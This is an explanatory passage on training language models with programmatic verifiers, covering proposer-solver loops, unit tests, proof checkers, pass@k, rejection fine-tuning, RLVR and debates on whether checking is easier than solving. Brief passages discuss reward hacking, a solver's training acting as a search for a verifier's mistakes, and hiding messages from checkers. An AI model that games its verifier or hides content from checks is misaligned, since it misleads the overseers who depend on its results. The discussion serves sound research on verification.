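# Programmatic Verifiers as Filters for Self-Generated Training Data

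## The generate, check and train loop

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, such as English, computer code or worked mathematics. Developers then improve the model on particular skills by giving it problems and adjusting it towards good answers. Producing those problems and answers takes a lot of work. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on training models for long, many-step tasks, cites a 2024 project that took five months of human effort to generate its data.

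A verifier, or checker, is a program that takes a problem and a candidate answer and returns accept or reject. The model makes many attempts at a problem, the verifier sorts them, and developers train the model on the sorted attempts. In the fullest version of the loop, the model also writes the problems. This creates two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. One model can alternate between the roles, or two models can take one each.

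### One problem, start to finish

Here is a problem that a model wrote for itself:

```python
def f(c: int):
    return c + 50000 == 174653
```

*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) includes an example of a puzzle generated by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The task is to find a value of `c` for which `f` returns True. To generate puzzles, the researchers prompted Codex with a series of existing puzzles without solutions, and the model continued the series.

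Some of the puzzles a proposer writes this way are useless, so each new puzzle must pass a task gate before a model trains on it. Haluptzok and colleagues removed duplicates, text that Python could not parse, and puzzles with trivial solutions. If a puzzle asked for an integer, they tried every value from −10 to 100 and rejected the puzzle if any of them worked. None of them solves the puzzle here, so it passes.

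The solver now receives the source code of `f` and writes a short function that returns its answer. Suppose it makes eight attempts. An interpreter, the program that executes Python code, runs each attempt and then runs `f` on the result. Three attempts add 50000 instead of subtracting it and return 224653, so `f` returns False. Two return the right digits as quoted text, which causes an error because Python will not add a number to text. One starts a search that never ends and hits a time limit (one second in the 2022 experiment), which counts as a rejection. One of the remaining two returns `174653 - 50000` and the other writes 124653 outright, and `f` returns True for both.

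Developers add those two solutions, each paired with the puzzle, to the training set. They then fine-tune the model, adjusting its internal weights so that, given this puzzle, it assigns a higher probability to the text of the accepted solutions. The updated model then writes and solves more puzzles. One subtraction puzzle teaches the model almost nothing, so the method needs many varied pairs. With a million of them, Haluptzok and colleagues more than doubled their models' accuracy on puzzles written by people.

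At no point did anyone tell the interpreter that the answer was 124653. It only had to evaluate a condition.

### What a verifier compares with what

The puzzle format comes from *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021), where the verifier's source code is the whole problem. There is no answer key and no English description to misread. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the code runs through a proposed list of moves, stops if a larger disk lands on a smaller one, and tests whether all the disks have reached the third tower. One task type in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does have an answer key, which an interpreter computes. The proposer writes a program and an input, the interpreter runs the program to get the output, and the solver has to predict that output. The check is whether the prediction equals the computed output.

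Unit tests apply when the answer is a program. Each test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the output with what the test's author expects. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because many different programs compute the same function, so resemblance to any one of them is weak evidence that a program is correct. They also built a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code cannot reach the host machine or the network.

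For mathematics, the usual verifier is an answer matcher. It extracts the final answer from the response, often from a box that the instructions require, and compares it with a reference answer. It does not check the reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, points out that a matcher that compares strings may wrongly treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

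A proof checker accepts a proof only if it establishes a given formal statement. Lean does this for mathematics, and Verus does it for programs in Rust. Each problem for Verus is a formal specification of which inputs the program must handle and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and any proof code the checker needs. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a training loop on Verus because a proof it accepts covers every permitted input, while a unit test covers one.

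### Two kinds of error, and a confusing word

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. In the corresponding terms from logic, a sound verifier accepts only answers that meet the specification, and a complete verifier accepts every answer that does.

Suppose a sorting task has three unit tests, which use the lists [1, 2, 3], [] and [3, 2, 2, 1]. A program that reverses a list when its first element is larger than its last, and otherwise leaves it alone, passes all three but turns [2, 3, 1] into [1, 3, 2]. The tests are a partial check because they cover only part of what the task asks, and partial checks produce false positives. HumanEval's tests had this weakness. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) increased the number of tests 80-fold, almost every score fell.

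Programmers commonly call such a test suite "incomplete" because it leaves cases out. A logician would call it unsound, because it accepts answers that do not meet the specification, and would use "incomplete" for a checker that rejects correct answers. Wilf and colleagues use the word in both senses, so a reader who assumes one meaning throughout their paper will misread one of their claims. They warn that unit tests written by a model can be "incomplete", meaning that wrong programs pass, and they describe Verus as sound but not complete, meaning that it rejects some correct programs.

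Soundness is also relative to the specification, which may differ from what its author meant. If a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a sound checker will accept a program that always returns an empty list. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about Lean, which checks that a proof establishes the formal statement but cannot check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

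### Counting successes

The pass rate of a problem is the share of the solver's attempts that the verifier accepts. In the toy example it is 2/8, or 0.25. Developers treat it as a measure of how hard the problem is for this solver, and it changes as the solver learns.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each problem by drawing n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones and computing

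$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 groups, 15 of them without a success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Chen and colleagues average this estimate over all the problems in a set. They show that using the observed pass rate as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate, which is 0.68 in this example.

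The two measures can differ greatly on a hard problem. For one HumanEval problem, a single attempt by the largest Codex model passed the tests with probability 0.005. A hundred independent attempts at that rate would include at least one pass about 39% of the time. The count c includes every sample the verifier accepted, so pass@k is too high when the check is partial.

### Two uses for a verdict

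The simpler use is as a filter on data. In rejection fine-tuning, developers sample several attempts per problem, discard those that the verifier rejects, and train the model to imitate the rest. If D* is the set of accepted pairs of problem x and answer y, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D^*|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^*}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to answer y. (Practice varies in the details. Wilf and colleagues keep at most one accepted answer per problem, for example, while Haluptzok and colleagues kept up to eight.) Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the filter to written-out reasoning: the model explains its way to an answer, and the explanation enters the training set only if the answer matches the key. After each round they trained the original model afresh on the new collection,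 to avoid overfitting.

Zelikman and colleagues also showed that this filter is close to reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula for improving the expected reward multiplies each attempt's contribution by its reward, which removes failed attempts just as the filter does. A problem the model never solves therefore contributes nothing, and in their experiments progress stopped once the model could solve no new problems. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer, had it write an explanation that led there, and then trained it on the explanation as though there had been no hint.

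The other use makes the verdict itself the reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The most common version uses group relative policy optimization, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The solver makes G attempts at the same problem, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each attempt receives an advantage:

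$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the average of the G rewards and s is their standard deviation, which measures their spread. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. Two further terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to a reference copy. In the toy example the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If only one of the eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, because a rarer success is more standard deviations above the mean. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

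Rejection fine-tuning discards the answers that the verifier rejects, whereas RLVR also learns from them. If the verifier rejects a correct answer (a false negative), rejection fine-tuning only loses that example, but RLVR's group-relative update makes the model less likely to produce it. Wilf and colleagues chose rejection fine-tuning for this reason, since Verus rejects some correct programs. False positives are harmful in both methods, because both make accepted answers more likely.

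In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. An answer matcher scored the mathematics, and test cases scored the code. The company decided against using a neural reward model, a second network trained to grade answers, for these tasks because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while real performance stalls or drops.

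### Why people call it self-play

The name comes from board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that began with random moves and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It was given only the rules of each game, which scored each final position as −1, 0 or +1. The task stayed the same, but the opponent was always the current version of the program, so it became harder to beat as the program improved.

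A programming language has rules, as Go does, but they determine only what a given program does, not which programs are worth writing. Haluptzok and colleagues observe that Go has a clear condition for winning and code generation does not, so the model has to invent each problem along with a test for it. A programming puzzle provides both, because writing the problem means writing its verifier. But a verifiable puzzle may not be instructive. A proposer could generate trillions of verifiable additions that would be useless outside arithmetic, or puzzles that have no solution. Many later loops therefore use the solver's pass rate to steer the proposer.

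"Self-play" is a loose name for these loops, since they have no winner or loser. They are distinctive because people have to supply so little. According to Zhao and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations needs problems, worked reasoning and answers, while RLVR needs only problems and answers. Their own system starts with neither problems nor answers, but it still needs an interpreter, and Zhao and colleagues specified the three types of task that the model may pose.

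The loop descends from AlphaZero (2017), which showed how far a program could get with only the rules of a game. *Programming Puzzles* (2021) supplied problems that a machine could check without an answer key, along with solvers that learned from their own earlier solutions. *STaR* (2022) applied the same idea to reasoning in words. Both used problems that researchers supplied; the 2022 puzzle experiment added a model that wrote its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then made RLVR prominent, when training raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Later that year, *Absolute Zero* and *Propose, Solve, Verify* combined proposer and solver in one loop. *CompassPlay* (2026) keeps the coding tasks of *Absolute Zero* and changes only the proposer's reward. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) moves to optimisation problems, where specialised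 software computes the reference value, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) moves to long tasks in which the verifier inspects the state of the environment.

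## Why checking can be easier than solving, and when it is not

The subset-sum problem is to decide whether any of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose the list is 137, 264, 389, 452, 518, 673, 741, 826, 905 and 998, and the target is 2,294. If someone proposes 264, 452, 673 and 905, a checker finds those four numbers on the list, does three additions and compares the total with the target. Without a proposal, a solver has to search for a combination that works. Each number is either in the sum or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and the simplest method tries them in turn.

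The gap widens quickly as the list grows. For a hundred numbers of thirty digits each, the check takes at most 99 additions and a comparison, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that tried a billion every second could take 40 trillion years. A faster method is to split the list into two halves, compute the 2⁵⁰ possible sums of each half, sort one set, and then, for each sum in the other set, search the sorted set for the number that brings the total to the target. This takes about 10¹⁷ steps, or a little over three years at the same speed, on a machine that can store a quadrillion sums. How much easier checking is than solving therefore depends on the best search method known, which may improve.

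### Certificates and NP

The four proposed numbers are a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker confirm a "yes" answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate. More exactly, let L be the set of instances of a problem whose answer is yes. The problem belongs to NP if there are a checking program V and a polynomial q such that, for every instance x,

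$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le q(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=\text{accept}$$

Here w is the certificate and the bars denote length. V must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. In subset-sum, x is the list together with the target, and w is the selection. If the true answer is no, V rejects every w.

The definition does not require any evidence for a "no". To show that no selection adds up to the target, someone has to rule out all of them, and nobody knows a short certificate for that in general. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003, and anyone with the map data could confirm its length with about 25,000 additions. By June, researchers had established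 that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units. They proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest only in May 2004, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine.

### What P versus NP leaves open

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can decide in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem itself can ignore the certificate. Theorists have proved that a polynomial-time method for subset-sum, the route problem (in the form "is there a route within this budget?"), or any one of thousands of other problems would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP.

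No one has proved that such a method is impossible. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, give the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs, but no known search is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. P versus NP is the question of whether a fast search exists for this and every other NP problem, and it was still open in December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe the answer is no. So the claim that some problems are far harder to solve than to check is a conjecture in this theory.

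The conjecture is also about worst cases, and many cases are much easier. Subset-sum, for example, is as hard as any problem in NP, but it is easy when the numbers are short. Suppose the hundred numbers have three digits instead of thirty. Every possible sum is then below 100,000, so a program can go through the list once, keeping a table of the sums it can reach so far. This takes about ten million steps, which a computer can do in a moment.

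The theory also reveals little about problems of any particular size. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a long list of three-part conditions all hold. If correct, the algorithms refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow any solution must be. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes that OpenAI's method still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not settle P versus NP, and that no independent reviewer had validated the method when the company announced it. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, which are too large for anyone to write down.

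Training involves one particular model and problems of modest size, and a problem's usefulness depends on how often that model solves it. The puzzle in the previous section's toy example needed only a single subtraction, which is not hard in the theoretical sense, yet the solver failed six times out of eight and so had something to learn. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an example at the other extreme, in which someone must recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product. A computer can check an answer in a split second, but finding one is practically impossible, so a solver would fail every time and learn nothing. A proof that P differs from NP would not make either problem more useful for training. The loop needs problems that the current model gets right some of the time and that a program can check quickly.

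### Where a cheap check comes from

A subset-sum answer is easy to check because the problem statement contains everything the checker needs. The checker adds the chosen numbers and compares the total with the target. Likewise, a Sudoku checker reads each row, column and box of the completed grid and compares the grid with the printed clues. The programming puzzles in the previous section are easy to check for the same reason.

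A competition problem in mathematics usually lacks this structure. If the final answer is 204, a reader cannot tell from the number alone that it is right. The check is easy only because somebody has already solved the problem and written the answer down. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) describes this as doing work beforehand to make later checks easier, and he counts test suites for programming problems as another example. Preparation does not always make checking trivial. Wei points out that a list of famous players would help in checking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but many correct answers would still need looking up.

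In these cases, the work of solving the problem is spread over many attempts. If an expert spends an hour on a reference solution and the solver makes 16 attempts at the problem, as in the training of *DeepSeek-R1*, the expert's work comes to less than four minutes per attempt, and the matcher adds almost no time. This saving applies only to problems with prepared answers. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that can be checked on their own, such as a coding task that includes its tests, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as an answer key. A problem that a model has just invented has no key unless something computes one, for example by building the problem backwards from its answer.

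The third source is a process that a checker can run. When the solver in *Absolute Zero* predicts a program's output, the interpreter finds the true output by executing every step. The check may take as many steps as the task, but it is easier because an interpreter executes millions of steps a second without error, while a language model works through them in text and makes mistakes.

In a training loop, adding two 900-digit numbers is easier to check than to solve, because the solver is a language model and the checker is a few lines of Python that add the numbers in well under a millisecond. Wei describes this task as nearly symmetric because checking the sum often takes as much work as doing it. That is true for a person with a pencil, who has to go through some 900 columns either way. But the symmetry is in the number of steps, and a developer cares about time and errors. Wei's other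 near-symmetric example, checking a data-processing program, is less affected. Following someone else's program closely enough to be sure that it works can take as long as writing one, and running it once does not show that it is correct.

A checking process is more useful when it is fast. Wei gives the example of an invented diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a few seconds to propose and years to test on a population. The test would eventually show whether the diet works, but far too slowly for training a model, which requires thousands of such results.

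### Wei's "verifier's law"

Wei draws a general conclusion, which he calls verifier's law: how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
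- The verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

His explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can take many small steps, each with a clear signal about whether it has improved. Slow checks reduce the number of steps, and noisy checks make each step less informative. This is plausible and fits the loop described so far. An interpreter easily meets the conditions on speed and scale, but whether it meets the condition on accuracy depends on the tests, and a partial check can be very inaccurate.

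An accept-or-reject verifier does not meet the last condition, because it gives the same verdict to a near miss and to nonsense. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have this limitation, but replies that averaging the verdicts over many examples yields a continuous score. That score ranks solvers, but the condition requires ranking answers to a single problem, and the average cannot rank two failed answers.

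AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best, shows why ranking attempts matters. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Every valid arrangement can be scored by the size of the outer hexagon, so the system can tell a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one and build on it. Factoring does not allow this, because checking a wrong factor does not show how close it was.

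Factoring is also the best test of whether the law holds. It meets the first four conditions as well as any task could. If "possible to solve" means only that an answer exists, the law predicts that AI will learn to factor the product of two 1,000-digit primes. If it means that a practical method exists, nobody knows whether the law applies to factoring, and a failure would never count as evidence against the law. The test is still undecided. In late November 2026, Basu and Sabin reported that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption, much of which relies on problems of this type. They also reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back cryptographic discoveries.

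Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That leaves almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so we cannot tell how much of the progress came from verifiability. Wei's claim of proportionality also cannot be tested, because he gives no scale for either quantity. He does make one testable prediction, that within the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

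The law is better treated as a rule of thumb for identifying the tasks for which a developer can build a training loop at all. For the loop to make progress, the solver must also sometimes succeed, a condition missing from the list. Wei's AlphaEvolve example also differs from ordinary training in its aim. As he notes, the system can fit itself entirely to one problem because only the solution to that problem matters. A developer who trains a model on a million puzzles wants it to do better on other puzzles.

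Wei also lists tasks that are harder to check than to solve. For example, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus describes the same problem in academic publishing, where AI can generate a paper in minutes but each submission takes a reviewer hours. His rule is never to combine an unlimited producer with a limited checker, and he concludes that automated papers need automated verification.

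### Wentworth's counterexample

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that cases where checking is harder than solving are not mere exceptions. He says that people who believe checking is easier have usually taken the idea from P versus NP. But NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. He argues that the conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore supports only a much less impressive claim, that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

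His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial. Deciding whether a given program halts is, in general, impossible, as Alan Turing proved. Suppose someone had written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returned the right answer for program `p` on input `x`. Then anyone could write this:

```python
def d(p):
    if halts(p, p):
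        while True:
            pass
```

When `d` runs on its own source code, it loops forever if `halts` returns True and stops at once if `halts` returns False. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Several commenters object that the example compares two unrelated tasks. "Generating" usually means finding a solution to a problem that someone else has set. In Wentworth's example it means producing any one program with a certain property, so the author can pick the simplest, while the verifier must handle any program it is given. Another commenter adds that if both sides face the same yes-or-no question, checking cannot be harder than solving, because the verifier can ignore the submission and solve the problem itself.

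The objection is correct about the theory, but the example still applies to training loops, where a verifier has to deal with whatever the solver writes. One commenter offers a cleaner example than halting. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Both tasks are finite, and generation is clearly easier. The difficulty goes away if the two primes are supplied with the product. For this reason, another commenter thinks Wentworth has misunderstood "verify", which in this theory means checking a proof of the answer, something his program did not come with.

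The first reply under the post argues, more practically, that a verifier doesn't need to judge every program, as long as it recognises enough good ones. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the person who ordered it can ask for a taller one. Similarly, if someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, the sensible response is to send it back.

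The training loop already works this way. Haluptzok and colleagues gave each attempt one second to run, and their interpreter rejected slow programs without deciding whether they would ever halt. Another commenter suggests an even simpler rule: accept a program only if it contains no loops and no recursive calls (calls by which a program runs itself again). Such a checker always finishes, and it is sound because it never accepts a program that runs forever. It is very far from complete, but a filter can tolerate that when samples are easy to generate.

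### When someone is trying to get past the checker

Asking again helps when an answer looks doubtful, but not when a wrong answer looks right. A second commenter argues that verification becomes hard when an adversary, possibly only an implicit one, searches for cases that will fool the verifier. In this view, everyday experience is misleading because people rarely demand a complete check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every mistake, and catching fraud is easier than committing it only if missing some of it is acceptable.

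The writer who gave the sand example replies that an attacker has the advantage of hiding a flaw in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere, but that finding the flaw is also a search problem whose answers are easy to check. Finding a security hole in a program may take weeks, but whoever finds it can prove it exists by breaking in. He adds that he has looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and that laypeople can quickly understand the tricks once someone points them out.

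His opponent objects that if there were flaws people could not recognise even after an explanation, they would mostly go unnoticed, so a lack of known examples proves little. The reply is that people can still look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see whether they become more common. A third participant raises what seems the more serious difficulty, which is that a helper that points out flaws lets people fix them one at a time but never establishes that none remain.

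Training makes a solver more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts, so it is in effect a search for the verifier's mistakes, even without any intent to deceive. Rejecting an answer and asking for another therefore protects the training loop much better against unclear answers than against wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

### One output or every input

Much of the disagreement comes down to the word "all". To check one answer, a verifier evaluates one condition, R(x, y), on a problem x and an answer y. If the answer is a program p, and the task is to write a program that works, the condition becomes

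$$\text{for every permitted input } x,\quad R(x, p(x)) \text{ holds}$$

Checking an answer to a puzzle such as `c + 50000 == 174653` takes a single evaluation. A function that takes one byte has 256 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. A function that sorts lists of any length has infinitely many possible inputs.

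A single input can still be enough to show that a program is wrong. The faulty sorting program in the previous section passed its three tests but fails on [2, 3, 1]. There is no similarly short evidence that a program is correct, because that evidence has to cover every input. Complexity theorists call problems with short certificates for "no" answers co-NP, and one commenter under Wentworth's post places certain safety questions nearer to that class than to NP. He says that if the question is whether a plan contains a hidden message, showing someone the plan does not make it easy to confirm that there is none.

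Wei writes in his essay that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that the pages they open appear as they should, but not that every possible sequence of requests keeps other users' messages private. A commenter in the Wentworth discussion observes that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure. Another notes that most websites do not let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format in which harmful content is easier to rule out. Designers of training tasks can likewise require answers in a form that is easier to check.

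### Rice's theorem, and programs that carry proofs

For programs in general, no cleverness can produce a complete check on all inputs. Rice's theorem says that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given property, provided that the property concerns what the program computes (as opposed to how its text looks) and that some programs have it and others do not. "Sorts every list correctly" is one such property. The proof uses the halting problem. Take any program `p` and input `x`, and write

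```python
def g(items):
    p(x)
    return sorted(items)
```

If `p` halts on `x`, then `g` sorts every list. If `p` runs forever, `g` never returns anything. A program that could always determine whether `g` sorts correctly could therefore also determine whether `p` halts on `x`, which Turing showed no program can do in every case.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. The checker can therefore require the author to submit a proof with the program, an arrangement called proof-carrying code. As a commenter under Wentworth's post puts it, "Does this program compute this function?" is undecidable, while "Is this a proof that it does?" is easy. The checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, just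 as a few lines of algebra can establish a formula for all numbers.

Proofs can be very long and still be practical to check. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports on a formal proof of about 17 million lines, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, although the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it. Two tools also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the same as the library's own statement of the hypothesis. This check was needed because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not have counted as a proof of the hypothesis.

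In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study the same division for assertions, which are statements about what a program does. They distinguish a program that must discover true assertions from one that only checks assertions it is given, and they prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both. Discovering assertions is the harder task, as the title indicates. Neither task is decidable in general, but whoever supplies an assertion to be checked has already done part of the work.

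A checker that accepts only proven programs must reject some correct ones, because some correct programs have no proof. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains why. If every true statement about programs had a proof in some system of axioms, a computer could list the system's theorems until it reached either "this program halts" or "this program does not halt". That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Any real tool will also reject correct programs when it fails to follow a valid argument.

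A proof checker such as Verus, which *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses, also shifts work to the solver, which must write proof code as well as the program. A model can write a correct program and still fail at the proof code.

### Handing research to AI

Someone must still write the specification, and here the dispute extends to delegating research. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and so expects people to hand much of alignment work to AI systems and check the results. Wentworth expects such work to go wrong in ways nobody notices. He compares it to the things in his house. He believes that researching any one of them in depth would usually reveal faults he had not known to look for. Manufacturers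 have little reason to fix faults that buyers do not see.

The discussion under the post gives more examples. Someone who hires a contractor to write part of an app could in principle use formal verification to check the code, but stating what they want in a formal language may take as much work as writing the code. Someone who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values could not write a formal specification. A proof would not help, because they could not tell whether its assumptions about their values were correct.

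One participant replies that the refrigerator is a poor argument about complexity, because choosing the best one is not a precise task. Counting all the solutions of a logical formula is precise, and a simple program can do it given enough time, though theorists believe that the count has no short certificate. For training with programmatic verifiers, this means that more computing power or a longer proof may help when a task is well defined but hard to check, but nobody can write a verifier for a task if they can't say what a correct answer is.

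Others defend the more modest claim that evaluating a piece of work usually takes less effort than producing work of the same complexity. A buyer with an hour to spend only needs to find a better keyboard than they could have built in that hour, not the best one possible. On this reading, Wentworth's examples of household goods show that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than making. Wentworth puts almost no probability on Christiano being right about how easy verification is, but he still sees a significant chance of successfully outsourcing most alignment work. One commenter suggests asking the AI to prove that its work is valid. He expects this to be more useful for theoretical research than for empirical work, since a physical device such as an air conditioner is plausibly much harder to validate than a mathematical proof.

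## Sampling many attempts and keeping those that pass

Suppose a solver gets a certain puzzle right in 2% of its attempts. Nobody would rely on it for a single answer, but a developer who wants training data can let it try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

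If a solver has a p = 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, then k = 128 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The interpreter discards the failures, and the training set gains an average of 2.56 correct solutions per problem.

At a pass rate of p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 50 attempts at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, 128 attempts have only a 12% chance of including one that passes.

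The formula applies to one problem at a time. If p is an average over problems with different pass rates, the formula overestimates the share that will be solved. Suppose a solver's overall pass rate on a large set of puzzles is 2%. If every puzzle has that rate, 128 attempts at each will solve about 92% of the set. If the solver always succeeds on one puzzle in fifty and never on the others, the same number of attempts will solve only 2% of the set.

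Easy problems also take up a larger share of the filtered data than hard ones. A problem with a 50% pass rate yields 64 accepted solutions from 128 attempts, 25 times as many as a problem with a 2% pass rate. Haluptzok and colleagues kept at most eight solutions per puzzle, a limit that reduces this ratio to about three.

### When no attempt succeeds

If p = 0, the formula gives zero for every k, and further sampling is useless. In practice, a developer who has seen only failures cannot tell whether p is zero or just small. A solver with a pass rate of 2.3% fails 128 times in a row about one time in twenty, and one with a pass rate of 10% fails four times in a row about two times in three.

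Groups as small as four are common where each attempt takes a lot of computation. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to repair bugs that a proposer has inserted into real software projects, and checks each repair by running the project's tests. In a preliminary run, the model made four attempts at each of 63 tasks. It failed every attempt on 47 tasks and passed every attempt on three, so only the 13 tasks with mixed results could contribute to a group-relative update.

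Their remedy is to use successful attempts from a teacher, a model whose outputs serve as training data for another. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts. After 12 training steps on the teacher's accepted repairs, the solver had both successes and failures on three of five tasks where it had previously failed every attempt. The sample is tiny, and luck could explain some of the improvement. A solver with a 20% pass rate that has just failed four times still has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in the next four attempts, without any training.

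The full experiment is better evidence, but its gains are modest. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks, two rounds of ordinary self-play after the initial training raised the model's score from 27.7% to 29.1%. Adding the teacher's repairs raised it to 29.9%, and choosing tasks by the gap between teacher and solver as well raised it to 31.7%. The usual teacher scores 38.5%, so the model is getting help from a stronger one.

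Reference solutions can also supply training data for problems that sampling never solves. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the training set the same size but replaced 230 of a model's own solutions to hard problems with one reference proof for each training problem that sampling had never solved. Pass@16 on hard problems rose by 2.8 points to 85.2%. Earlier, *STaR* handled unsolved problems by giving its model the correct answers as hints.

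### The puzzle experiment of 2022

Haluptzok and colleagues built entire training sets from attempts that passed. They took 155 training puzzles, which they used to prompt the proposer, and 228 test puzzles from P3, the puzzle collection that accompanies *Programming Puzzles*. The only human-written solutions in the process were five worked examples, which appeared in every prompt that asked for a solution.

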